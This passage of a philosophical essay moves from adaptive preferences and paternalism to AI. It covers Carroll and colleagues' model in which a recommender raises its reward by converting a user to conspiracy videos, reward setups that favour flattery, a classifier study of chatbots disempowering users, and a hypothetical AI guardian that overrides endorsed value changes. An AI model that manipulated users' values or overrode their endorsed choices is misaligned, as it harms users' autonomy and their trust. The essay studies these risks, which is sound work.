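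Pettigrew warns that if adaptation always removed this protection, there would be very little presumption against interfering with anyone. Enoch's criterion is narrower because it covers only preferences that injustice has shaped. Even so, it might weaken the protection of Pettigrew's gay activist, who came to value collective work because of persecution. If the police wanted to stop him from going to meetings, their own intimidation of him would have weakened one of the objections to stopping him. Enoch could say that plenty of other objections remain, but it is still uncomfortable that people could reduce what they owe someone by wronging him.

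A deficit may also give governments duties that don't involve overriding anyone. Enoch suggests that a state may owe its citizens the conditions for an autonomous life. If so, the state has already failed the hungry woman by the time she decides how much to eat, and it should try to keep the same thing from happening to her daughters.

### Reasons to hold back

Interference can make a person worse off by removing the best of her bad options. Suppose a woman becomes a man's third wife because unmarried women in her town can't earn a living. She would have preferred an equal marriage, so her preference isn't adaptive. A state that forbids the marriage and changes nothing else leaves her in poverty. Enoch thinks her lack of good options doesn't weaken the case for leaving her alone. He also sees some value in her choosing the least bad option rather than just ending up with it. But he allows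 that fighting an oppressive system may sometimes require taking such options away from some people.

An official would often struggle to tell this woman from one whose upbringing had taught her to want a plural marriage. Enoch thinks this uncertainty is a reason for modesty, though he notes that doing nothing is not always the safe course. A state might also protect all adults' marriages, knowing that some don't deserve it, because requiring officials to examine each wife's history would be intrusive and easy to abuse. Enoch accepts that broad protection can make sense, but he isn't sure that it settles the Mormon case, because he suspects that wives who were raised to want plural marriage are not rare.

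Even a correct judgment that someone's consent is defective doesn't guarantee that overriding it will turn out well. Interventions tend to succeed only partly, and they have drawbacks. Criminal charges against a plural husband, for example, could leave his wives and children without support.

People also disagree about which conditions are unjust. Mormons and their critics would disagree about whether a Mormon upbringing wrongs girls. Some liberals conclude that the state must stay neutral on such questions. Enoch rejects that view, but he thinks it is often extremely important to reach a modus vivendi, an arrangement that lets people with deep disagreements live together. Each side may then have to accept that some of its demands for justice will go unmet, without pretending that those demands were mistaken.

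### Having the last word

All these reasons depend on circumstances and might not apply to a powerful and well-informed official. The objection from sovereignty is harder to answer, because people can violate a person's sovereignty even when they bring her life closer to her own commitments, as the smoker's friends do when they throw away her cigarettes.

The hungry woman's problem is different, because her commitments are in doubt. But she can still have the last word about what she eats, and Enoch thinks that refusing to take such a choice seriously violates her sovereignty. In 2020 he left open how much this should count, suggesting that we might accept somewhat weaker grounds for interference when sovereignty is the only autonomy value at stake. *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (Enoch 2023) notes that Valdman denies that sovereignty has any value. Valdman's view seems to permit too much.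 If living by one's commitments were all that mattered, someone could take over a weak-willed person's life without harming her autonomy, as long as they could follow her commitments more faithfully than she could.

Gentle methods can also leave a person less than fully autonomous. Suppose a cafeteria owner knows that a customer keeps kosher but is tempted by bacon, so he puts the bacon below eye level. The customer can still take it, and if he doesn't, he is living up to his own commitments, so the owner has violated neither sovereignty nor nonalienation. Enoch thinks something is still missing, as it is when a skilled archer hits the bullseye by luck. To be fully autonomous, the customer must keep kosher because the decision was his, but a good explanation of why he did so here must also mention where the owner put the bacon. Enoch leaves open when such nudges are wrong. But an aid worker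 who got the hungry woman to eat more by rearranging the serving dishes would have improved her health without making her any more autonomous.

Sovereignty is more complicated in politics, where decisions belong to many people. In *Autonomy as Non-alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics* (2022), Enoch asks whether either non-alienation or sovereignty is more basic than the other. A voter among millions never has the last word, and many philosophers conclude that voting can't make people autonomous. Lovett and Zuehl, in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, reply that citizens can be joint authors of their political affairs. If they are right, setting aside a vote because some voters had defective preferences also overrides everyone else who took part.

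### Berlin's warning

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin feared that rulers would deny they were overriding anyone. His lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) distinguished negative freedom, the absence of interference by others, from positive freedom, being one's own master. He thought the positive idea was easy to abuse, because once people divide a person into a higher self and a lower one, a ruler can claim to speak for the higher self, and may identify it with a class, a nation or a church. The ruler can then coerce people "in the name, and on behalf, of their 'real' selves".

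Berlin accepted that it is sometimes right to coerce people for a good they fail to see, such as public health. He objected to the further claim that they already want this good because they would want it if they were wiser, and so are not being coerced. He called this a "monstrous impersonation". Lukacs came close to it when he credited the Communist Party with the consciousness that workers ought to have.

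Enoch argues that the hungry woman's preference is not fully hers, but he doesn't claim that some hidden part of her wants to eat. In a footnote he suggests that oppression may have left her with no possible life that is really hers, in which case nobody can claim to act for her real self. He also holds that forcing her would still violate her sovereignty. But Berlin worried about how people use ideas as well as whether they are valid. An official who is told that interference would not violate a woman's nonalienation may ignore the objection that it would violate her sovereignty.

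### Who is entitled to say?

Many people object even to a critic who only says that someone is mistaken about her interests. McCoy (2014), in *“False Consciousness” and Democracy*, quotes Rosen, who asked what entitles such critics to assume they occupy "the vantage-point of truth and enlightenment". If they can't answer, their diagnosis looks like a way to discredit opponents without arguing with them. McCoy thinks this would be especially objectionable in a democracy, where citizens expect others to take their disagreements seriously.

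The answer depends partly on what the critic means by an interest. In McCoy's example, an outsider can easily show that people in Cleveland have a stake in the next mayoral election, even if they have never heard of it. It is much harder to show that voting for the Democrat is in their interest, because the critic has to say what residents need, what they need it for, and which need matters more when two conflict. A professor who goes abroad alone for research may advance her career and strain her family, so an observer who says she acted against her interests is claiming that staying at home was clearly better overall.

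A person's interests also depend partly on her own aims. A professional cyclist may need 4,000 calories a day, but only because she has chosen to race. People can also be wrong about how to achieve their aims, as when someone who hopes for a career in politics misjudges what will help. McCoy concludes that charges of false consciousness are justified in some contexts. Charges that appeal to the person's own aims seem the easiest to justify, because she can check them herself.

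Lukes also defends such judgments. In a passage Enoch quotes, Lukes concedes that talk of real interests and false consciousness "evokes bad historical memories" and can seem patronizing, but denies that these ideas are inherently illiberal or paternalist. This seems right, within limits. A doctor can know that the hungry woman's body needs more food, whatever she believes. He is less able to judge whether eating more would be best for her overall, since she might lose the goodwill of relatives she depends on. Even if he did know, that wouldn't give him the right to decide for her, just as knowing that smoking harms his patients doesn't entitle him to confiscate their cigarettes.

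### Khader's rules

Khader's advice to aid workers in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* addresses both what outsiders know and what they may do. Her approach, which she calls deliberative perfectionism, relies on a view of human flourishing, but the people whose preferences are in question help decide what is wrong and what to do about it.

On this approach, an aid worker who suspects that a woman's preference is adaptive should presume that she has a reason for her choice and ask her what it is. If the hungry woman says that her mother-in-law controls the grain and punishes daughters-in-law who take more, her values may not be the problem. If she says that she deserves less, he has better evidence for his suspicion, but he should still discuss it with her and try to change the conditions around her before considering anything stronger. For example, he might help the village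 women set up their own grain store, so that she could eat more or continue as before.

In the conversation, the woman may say what she thinks the worker wants to hear, or what her husband has told her to say, so the worker should at least speak to her in private. Changing the conditions isn't neutral either, because a grain store would take power from the mother-in-law, who may have waited decades for it. The approach is also slow, so it offers less guidance when someone's life is in immediate danger. Its advantage is that if the worker has misjudged the woman, he has given her an option she doesn't use, whereas a mistaken ban would have taken away something she had good reason to want.

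### The French headscarf bans

France has overridden choices of this kind on a large scale. In a 1994 circular, the education minister, François Bayrou, asked state schools to prohibit "ostentatious" religious signs, mainly Islamic veils, and in 2004 a law made the ban permanent. The circular's stated concerns were proselytism and disruption in schools, so the policy was not purely paternalistic. But ethnographic surveys suggested that most young women from Muslim families in France would rather not wear a veil. Some girls may have worn one only because their families insisted, but the ban also applied to girls who wanted to wear one.

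*Political Secularism and Muslim Integration in the West* (Abdelgadir and Fouka, 2020) compared Muslim women who turned 19 before and after France's 2004 ban on headscarves in public schools, using the change among non-Muslim women to allow for general trends. It found that the law reduced Muslim girls' secondary education and affected their later work and family lives, and attributed this partly to a greater sense of discrimination. The law also strengthened the women's religious and national identities, so it does not seem to have weakened their attachment to their faith.

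According to a column from the Economic Research Forum (2019), the gap in secondary attainment between Muslim and non-Muslim girls more than doubled. That description alone doesn't show how large the gap was, since it would fit a rise from 2 points to 5 or from 10 to 25.

Maurin and Navarrete Hernandez (2023), in *Behind the Veil*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They thought the 1994 circular mattered more, because by 2004 girls were already used to schools without veils. Using labour force surveys from 2005 to 2019, they compared French-born women whose fathers were nationals of mainly Muslim countries at birth with those whose fathers were French at birth. In the first group, women who reached puberty after the circular were markedly better educated than those who reached it before, and more of them married outside the group. Men from the same backgrounds showed no similar improvement.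 When the researchers repeated Abdelgadir and Fouka's comparison of women who turned 19 before and after 2004, using a sample about twice as large, they found no significant change. When they instead compared women by when they reached puberty, high school graduation among those from Muslim backgrounds also rose around 2004, but by less than around 1994.

The researchers suggest that the ban helped girls caught between classmates who disliked the veil and relatives who demanded it. Once schools forbade the veil, a girl could go without it and her family could hardly blame her. They could not test this directly, but the gains were larger among women whose mothers had never worked, which the researchers treat as a sign of a more traditional home.

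Montpetit (2026), in *Behind the Veil of Origin*, disputes both studies. He finds that the 1994 circular substantially reduced Muslim women's education, with lasting effects on their work and marriages, and argues that the earlier studies misclassified many women's religion. Such errors could make a loss look like a gain. In an invented example, 70 per cent of the women in the "Muslim" group are Muslim, and the ban lowers their graduation rate by 4 points. If the rate among the other 30 per cent rises by 12 points for unrelated reasons, the group's overall rate rises by 0.8 points.

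Montpetit finds no clear effect of the 2004 law, which fits with schools having already widely applied the ban. But he finds that Muslim women exposed to the 1994 circular were more likely to report religious discrimination, by 13 percentage points in one version of his paper and 10.2 in another, a rise of at least half in both versions.

The claim that the 2004 law harmed girls' schooling therefore now looks doubtful, and researchers still disagree, more than thirty years later, about whether the 1994 circular helped or harmed the girls it affected. Montpetit's study identifies a specific error in the earlier work, but it is new. The disagreement supports Enoch's warning about the practical uncertainties of intervention. It also means that a government could not have been sure that leaving the girls alone was better for them.

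None of these studies shows which girls had defective preferences. A girl whose parents forced her to wear a veil had not consented to it, so the ban did not override her consent and may have protected her. Another girl may have worn one out of a conviction fully her own. An average across both could hide a gain for one and a loss for the other. Many of the girls were minors, and states have more authority over children's schooling than over adults' lives.

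The 1994 circular looks a little like Khader's approach, because the ministry appointed two mediators and wanted schools to persuade families. About 3,000 families asked for explanations in the first year. Maurin and Navarrete Hernandez report that more than 95 per cent of them complied, and that 139 cases ended in exclusion. But the ministry had decided what it wanted before these conversations began. Since girls who refused could lose their places at school, compliance is weak evidence that families were persuaded.

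### Discounting consent without overriding it

The hungry woman's husband may defend himself by saying that she agreed to how they divide the food. If injustice shaped her consent, he can't use it to show that the division is fair. An aid agency can likewise reject it as proof that she isn't deprived. Discounting her consent as a justification for what other people do doesn't override her, because it doesn't stop her from doing anything.

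Medicine already separates defects in a patient's consent from the right to override his decisions. A misunderstanding can invalidate his agreement to an operation, but his refusal binds the surgeon even if he has misunderstood. In both cases, the defect gives the surgeon no new power over him. By the same reasoning, a defect in the hungry woman's consent should make others more careful about relying on it, not freer to give her orders.

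The two are harder to keep apart when the law acts against someone else. Enoch imagines that the would-be composer gives away her musical instruments and the state forbids the other person to take them. Both of them can complain about this. Similarly, if a government imprisons a plural husband on the ground that his wife's consent was defective, it punishes only him, but it also breaks up a household that she may want to keep. It would need strong reasons, such as violence or harm to the children. A court can refuse to treat her consent as final without going this far. It can decline to hold her to what she agreed to at eighteen if she wants to leave, and not interfere if she wants to stay.

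## How have AI researchers tried to separate legitimate value change from manipulation?

Families, customs and laws have always shaped what people want, and AI systems now do so too. Most work on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems follow people's wishes, assumes that what people want stays the same. Researchers who drop this assumption have to say which changes to a person's values an AI may cause and which count as manipulation.

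*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged, at three points in time, how immoral certain acts were. Conversations with a persuasive chatbot shifted their judgments. People found this chatbot about as likable and convincing as a neutral one, which the researchers take as a sign that most did not notice the influence. The inference is indirect, since someone can notice an attempt at persuasion without finding it especially convincing.

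### Three people who come to love jazz

Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, argues that a change in values is legitimate if the process that produced it was acceptable, much as a government can be legitimate because of how it took office, whatever one thinks of its policies. She avoids asking whether the new values are better, because the change also alters the standards a person would use to answer. For example, someone who has come to love jazz will probably think that loving jazz is an improvement.

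Her examples are three people who all end up loving jazz. Daniel once fell asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening carefully until he hears what a friend hears in it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommendation system starts showing them videos about it, and a few weeks later they are obsessed.

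Ammann thinks Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's is not. Daniel directed his own change and could have slowed it, stopped it or turned to something else, while the cult's methods took most of that control away from Elsa. Finley's case is less clear. Nobody coerced Finley, who nevertheless never set out to like jazz. The system also served a company's commercial interests, and such systems can encourage compulsive viewing, which makes it harder to stop.

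Like procedural accounts of autonomy, this test does not specify what people should value, and it has some of the same problems. The woman who goes hungry by custom did not direct her own upbringing, but no child does, so the test seems to count against everyone's moral education. She is free to stop, but her upbringing has left her with no wish to. Elsa may be in the same position by the end. The test therefore has to be whether a person could have turned back while she might still have wanted to. The test may also be too strict for changes that nobody can stop halfway. Pettigrew's Holt couldn't stop being a parent, yet what Holt learned from playing with the child seems sound.

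Ammann says self-determination doesn't settle every case and offers her account as a starting point. She wants to test it on parenting and education. She also accepts that it would rule out some changes many people would welcome, such as making everyone in the world peaceful at the press of a button without involving them in the decision.

On her view, preventing legitimate change is also harmful. A society that stopped people from taking up pursuits that might change them would be authoritarian, even if it left their existing values alone. She draws on Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what is right and should therefore protect their ability to change their minds.

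An AI system could obstruct such changes without anyone intending it. Ammann adapts the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which a simple measure crowds out the richer value it was meant to capture. Students who concentrate on their grade averages may lose sight of curiosity, and are unlikely to notice the loss because they have stopped paying attention to it. Similarly, if George asks an AI assistant to find him a new hobby and it searches only for hobbies that fit his existing values, it will never suggest one that might have given him new values.

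### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI systems, a reward function gives each action a score, and the system learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest total. Carroll and colleagues let the scores depend on the person's state of mind, θ, so that an action *a* has the score *R*(*a*; θ), and they let the system's actions change θ. The system can then raise its total either by doing what the person wants or by changing those wants.

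In their main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy videos. In his natural state, Bob scores being left alone at 10 and the videos at −100. Watching them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores the videos at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system then leaves him alone for a step, he returns to his natural state.

Suppose the designers score each step by what Bob wants at that moment, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. Leaving him alone earns 10 per step. Showing him the videos earns −100 at the first step, when they disgust him, and 100 at each later step, when he is enthusiastic about them. The videos earn less than leaving him alone over two steps (0 versus 20) but more over three (100 versus 30), so a system that plans three or more steps ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues think that recommendation systems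 designed to maximize clicks over time have roughly this objective.

Planning only one step ahead would protect Bob, but it fails in other cases. For example, a system that plans this way will keep choosing clickbait because it gets a click now, even though it loses the user's trust later.

Designers could instead score every step by a single set of Bob's preferences. Initial reward uses what he wanted at the start, final reward uses what he wants at the end, and privileged reward uses what he wants in whichever state of mind the designers think is right. The table gives the totals over three steps when Bob begins in his natural state.

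| Whose scores count | Leave Bob alone | Show him the videos | Better choice on these scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment (real-time) | 30 | 100 | Videos |
| Bob at the start (initial) | 30 | −300 | Leave him alone |
| Bob at the end (final) | 30 | 300 | Videos |
| Natural Bob (privileged) | 30 | −300 | Leave him alone |
| Converted Bob (privileged) | −300 | 300 | Videos |

Final reward favours converting Bob even if the system acts only once, because the converted Bob scores that step at 100. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback. People rate replies after reading them, so a reply that flatters or misleads them may get a high rating.

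Initial reward protects Bob only because he started in his natural state. If the system had first met him as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep showing him the videos, and if he lost interest, it would try to revive it. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Initial reward can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that followed his original ambition would push him to become a poet and keep encouraging him long after he had come to loathe it.

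Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every state of mind the person could reach. Bob's case is ambiguous because his natural self wants the system never to show the videos and his converted self wants it always to show them. Giving one state of mind priority produces a definite answer, but somebody has to choose which one.

### The same numbers in another story

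Most people will side with the natural Bob. Carroll and colleagues then give another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and lies on the couch, scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised and feels energized, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

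Many people would now side with Diana as she is after the system has influenced her. Carroll and colleagues leave the question open, because she may have good reason to want some peace. But if showing Bob the videos is wrong and nudging Diana is right, no rule based only on the numbers can get both cases right.

The model doesn't record whether the system changed each person's mind by offering evidence or by wearing them down, or whether the person had asked for its help. If Diana installed the trainer for days like this and can switch it off, she does fairly well on Ammann's test, whereas Bob wanted never to see the videos. However, people may also side against the converted Bob because they think conspiracy theories are false, and with the energized Diana because they think exercise is good for her. Ammann hoped to avoid such judgments about where each person ended up.

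Carroll and colleagues suggest that a richer model could let people score changes in their own preferences. The natural Bob could then object both to the videos and to becoming a conspiracy theorist. This would be an improvement, but the converted Bob could also score the change, and he would presumably approve of it.

### When only doing nothing is safe

Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule, which they call ParetoUD. A policy may influence the person, but it passes only if every state of mind the person could reach scores it at least as highly as doing nothing. Designers then discard any passing policy that could be improved for one state of mind without making it worse for another.

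This rule can forbid everything except inaction, which always passes because it is the baseline for comparison. Showing Bob even one video is worse than inaction on his natural scores, so the system must leave him alone. The rule also forbids the trainer from nudging Diana, even if she needs it. Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that the rule would often recommend inaction in real settings. Carroll and colleagues concede that it is very conservative, and suggest that if no useful action passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

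Doing nothing also isn't neutral when other people are already shaping someone's preferences. If a nutrition assistant never suggested anything the hungry woman might reject, the custom would keep shaping her preferences and her daughters'. Carroll and colleagues consider judging a system by the preferences people would have developed without it, but in her case the custom produced those preferences. They point out that this approach gives up on helping people change in better ways than they would have without the system.

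### Asking a wiser self

Designers might give priority to what a wiser version of the person would want. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed that such a system should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The volition is coherent to the extent that these imagined wishes agree. Yudkowsky was writing about humanity, but Carroll and colleagues note that the same reasoning can apply to one person.

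The proposal goes further than Harsanyi's or Railton's appeal to informed preferences, because it is based on what people would want if they had grown as well as learned more facts. Its attraction is that an AI built this way in a society that accepted slavery would not have been bound to preserve slavery.

Nobody can consult the wiser self, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that any technique could recover its preferences from the biased and inconsistent answers people actually give. Derek's case also shows that acting on a chosen set of preferences can move a person away from those preferences.

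In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises the deeper doubt that there may be no single wiser self to find. A person could develop in many ways, depending on what she read first or which of her abilities grew fastest, and the people she might become could disagree about what matters. She can't use her idealized values to choose among them, since those are what she is trying to identify. Carlsmith thinks she may at some point have to decide what to stand for instead of discovering it. An AI that overrode her objections to act on its own forecast of her wiser wishes would be imputing a consciousness to her, much as Lukacs did to the workers.

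### What can a classifier see?

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for undue influence in real conversations. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, Claude's developer, used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with it during one week in December 2025. They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are inauthentic to her values, or her actions don't fit them.

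AI researchers have used the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might mislead her about whether endangered species live there. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above the forest, against her own sense of what matters. Or it might misstate her position when she asks it to write to the authorities for her.

A transcript rarely reveals a person's authentic values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For value judgments, this means users handing moral questions over to the AI. In one example from the classifier's instructions, a user wants to study art, but their parents favour engineering. The AI replies that the parents are right and the user should listen to them. That exchange alone counts as moderate potential because the AI is so confident and the stakes are high.

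Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Severe potential for distorted value judgments or actions was rarer. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for at least one of these distortions, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. All the conversations were with Claude, so the rates may differ for other chatbots.

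In a separate set of more than half a million user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower users got a thumbs up more often than average, whether they concerned beliefs, value judgments or actions. A company that trained its models to please users might therefore train them to take over users' judgment, which is the danger Carroll and colleagues saw in final reward. But the ratings don't show that users were wrong to be pleased, since people sometimes have good reason to defer to advice. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program used in training to predict which replies people will prefer. On 360 invented prompts, it neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering replies by much.

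The researchers also looked for cases in which the distortion had actually happened. For value judgments, an appendix requires that the user adopted a value from the AI and later expressed regret, discomfort or disavowal because of the AI's influence. It distinguishes this from "genuine moral learning", in which a user reflects on the AI's view, integrates it and feels that it represents her own values. Signs of legitimate development include pushing back, feeling clearer or relieved, and saying "I've decided" instead of "you convinced me". If the evidence is unclear, the classifier returns "unknown".

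Sharma and colleagues found no actual distortion of value judgments in the 1.5 million conversations. That could mean such distortion is rare, or that it usually succeeds. A user whom an AI has fully persuaded, like the converted Bob, will feel no regret and may speak with the same clarity and conviction as someone who has learned something. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may not notice a distortion, and those who do may never return to say so. The chatbot experiment gives some reason to take the first possibility seriously.

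Their findings about beliefs support the same conclusion. Most users who had adopted conspiracy theories or other distorted beliefs with the AI's encouragement went on believing them and expressed no regret. The classifier could still find these cases because it could judge whether a belief was false or unfounded, but it had no comparable way to check a value.

Regret can also be a misleading sign of distortion. Suppose the hungry woman talks to an AI and decides that she deserves as much food as her husband. Her family shames her, and she tells the AI that it talked her into something that isn't really her. Under the rubric, her brief change of mind would probably count as the distortion. If she had instead told the AI that a good wife eats last and it had agreed, that would not count as a distortion of her values, because she already held that view.

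The classifier's ratings were within one level of human raters' on a four-level scale more than 95 per cent of the time. This is evidence that it applies the rubric much as people do, but not that the rubric can identify authentic values. The classifier works from what a user writes in one conversation, so it can't determine how she acquired her values or whether she will still hold the new ones in a year.

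### Rules for models and stewards for users

AI companies have mostly tried to restrict how their models may influence people. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and written with Carlsmith's help, tells the model not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution also treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, for example by manipulating them psychologically, hiding relevant facts or emphasizing facts selectively.

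The idea of disclosure resembles Colburn's test for covert influence and handles the same cases well, such as the cinema's hidden adverts. Rules about methods are also easier to check than rules about authentic values, since developers can inspect what a model wrote. But a model that gave millions of people the same honest arguments could follow these rules and still move them all in the same direction. The rules also offer little guidance on how a model should treat values that other people have taught openly, like the hungry woman's.

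*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes value-stewardship agents, which would help users act on their lasting values instead of reinforcing momentary impulses. Users could inspect and contest the agent's record of what they care about. A more ambitious version would help users develop their moral views. The proposal leaves open how to reliably distinguish such help from subtle manipulation.

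A steward that holds people to their present values might also stop them from growing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises this worry, drawing on the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on experiences that change what a person values. It suggests that an assistant should rapidly update its model of the user's values, which might partly prevent lock-in. But rapid updating doesn't stop the assistant from causing changes in those values. An assistant that had converted Bob would soon learn that he loves conspiracy videos and give him more of them.

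Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how an AI system may change people while trying to improve their lives. One condition is that a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values should not seriously conflict. Another is that she should endorse what happened when she looks back on it with the preferences she has at the end. The converted Bob could satisfy both conditions, and so could the woman who goes hungry, whose wants and values fit together. Kanwal and Tran also say that changes in values should be epistemically grounded and bounded against manipulation. Those requirements could rule out Bob's conversion, but applying them requires a way to distinguish legitimate change from manipulation, which the first two conditions don't provide.

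Designers can take some precautions without settling what counts as manipulation. An assistant could ask a user in advance what kinds of influence she wants, tell her when it is trying to change her mind, and make it easy for her to stop. Diana could use such settings to decide when her trainer may nudge her, though her choice might depend on whether she was tired. Carroll and colleagues think their model could be extended to the changing preferences of a whole society. The precautions would be harder to apply at that scale, because citizens would disagree about which influences to allow, and some would want to stop a change that others regarded as moral learning.

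## What would an AI guardian be judging if it overrode an endorsed value shift?

Suppose a country puts an AI guardian in charge of its procedure for revising its basic values. The procedure requires open debate, honest information and a large majority in a referendum. The guardian doesn't govern, but it can block a revision if it concludes that people's endorsement isn't really their own. Nobody has built such a system, but some writers think advanced AI could enforce a rule for far longer than any human institution has. If they are right, a mistake in the rule could last just as long.

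### Why a guardian might last

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the argument in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Human regimes often change because leaders die, soldiers switch sides or foreign armies invade. AGI systems would not age, and an institution that relied on them would not need loyal human soldiers. If the institution already dominated the world, it would have no foreign armies to fear.

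Such an institution could also preserve its purpose more exactly. The framers of an old constitution can't tell a judge what they would have thought about a new problem, but an institution could store a whole AGI that understood its founders' intentions and consult it about hard cases. Keeping copies would protect the AGI from damage. If each of three copies has a 1 in 100 chance of an error at a given point, and the errors are independent, most of the copies will be wrong there only about once in 3,400 times. With five copies, that falls to about once in 100,000 times.

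An AGI that keeps learning about the world might drift from its original goals. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes one safeguard, reloading the original system to check its successors. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. They claim only that this would be feasible, and they are less sure about keeping an AGI's goals stable than about preserving its data. The economist Robin Hanson is more doubtful in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person but often change their values, and that software decays even though it doesn't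 age. But even a guardian that lasted two centuries would outlive everyone who had agreed to it.

A guardian that protects a procedure seems much less oppressive than one that protects particular values. If the founders lock in only a rule for changing values, rather than a religion, their descendants can still adopt any religion or none. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to resist all change except through a few endorsed processes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. They add that such an institution could probably prevent revolutions and still let people change the system by voting.

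But the guardian has to decide which votes and reflections count. Suppose a country might one day come to hold any of ten sets of values, and the guardian would reject people's endorsement of six of them as inauthentic. The country could then only ever act on the other four, even though the guardian's rule doesn't mention any of the ten. Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. Appointing this guardian seems to meet that definition, though they don't draw this conclusion themselves.

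### Two invented countries

In two imaginary countries, AI systems gradually took over a task because they did it better than people, and nobody asked the public's permission. In the voters' country, they took over government. Elections continue but no longer have any effect, because AI systems set taxes, run the courts and plan the schools whoever wins. In the soldiers' country, AI systems took over keeping the peace, and war has become impossible because they disarm any army before it can attack.

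Both populations used to value what they have lost. The voters thought a people should govern itself, even if it sometimes governs badly. The soldiers thought a good citizen should be ready to die for the country in war. At first, people in both countries minded the change. Then they stopped talking about it, teachers dropped it from their lessons, and children grew up unable to see why anyone had minded.

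Sixty years later, 85 per cent of each population have given up the old value and regard it as a foolish enthusiasm of their great-grandparents. They know how this happened, have thought about it, and approve. Each country has voted, under the guardian's procedure, to remove the old value from its constitution.

Many people would want the guardian to stop the voters but let the soldiers go ahead. The table applies the main tests for whether a preference is someone's own. Philosophers designed most of these tests for individuals, so applying them to whole countries extends their views.

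| Test | The voters | The soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| They approve of the new value on reflection | Pass | Pass |
| They would keep it if they knew its history | Pass | Pass |
| No covert influence explains it | Pass | Pass |
| They would keep it if fully informed | Pass | Pass |
| They did not reverse a ranking when an option disappeared | Fail | Fail |
| The new value would survive the option's return | Probably fail | Probably fail |
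| They could have stopped the change while they still wanted to | Fail | Fail |
| They had valuable alternatives | Depends on the worth of self-government | Depends on the worth of readiness to die |
| The new value is not seriously bad | Depends on the worth of self-government | Depends on the worth of readiness to die |
| Injustice towards them did not shape it | Depends on whether people have a right to govern themselves | Depends on whether people have a right to fight |

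The tests in the upper rows give the same results for both countries because both changes happened in the same way. If reflective approval is enough to make a value shift legitimate, the guardian must let the voters give up self-government. If adaptation is enough to make it illegitimate, the guardian must preserve the soldiers' constitution, which honours a willingness to die in wars that can't happen.

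The soldiers can defend their change by saying that readiness to die was useful while there were wars and no longer is. The voters can say something similar about elections, which were useful for getting rid of bad governments and may seem pointless if AI systems govern well. To accept the first defence and reject the second, the guardian must hold that self-government is worth having for its own sake and that readiness to die is not.

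Thoughtful people have disputed both parts of that judgment. Plato thought government should belong to those who understand it. The philosopher William James, who opposed war, argued in *The Moral Equivalent of War* (1910) that a peaceful society would still need martial virtues such as fearlessness and the surrender of private interest.

Enoch's criterion separates the two countries if people have a right to govern themselves but no right to a chance to fight. In that case, whoever let the elections become powerless wronged the voters, who now care less about the self-government they lost. This verdict is probably right. But the guardian would be relying on a view about what people are entitled to, and it would struggle to explain why they are entitled to self-government but not to a chance to fight without saying that self-government matters more.

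Most of the voters now reject that view and think nobody wronged them. So the guardian would be using the value they gave up to show that they gave it up improperly, which is close to the circularity Pettigrew found in Enoch's criterion.

A designer might try to avoid this problem by pointing out that elections, unlike wars, are part of how a society changes its mind. If voters give up self-government, they may lose the means of getting it back, and the guardian's job is to protect those means. This seems the best way to distinguish the two cases without asking whether self-government is good in itself.

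However, this reply is about the consequences of the shift, and it would apply just as well if the voters' new value were entirely their own. It also assumes that a society ought to stay able to change its mind, which is another value the voters may no longer share. It implies, too, that the guardian should have acted when the elections stopped working, not sixty years later when people had stopped minding.

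### Judging a population instead of a person

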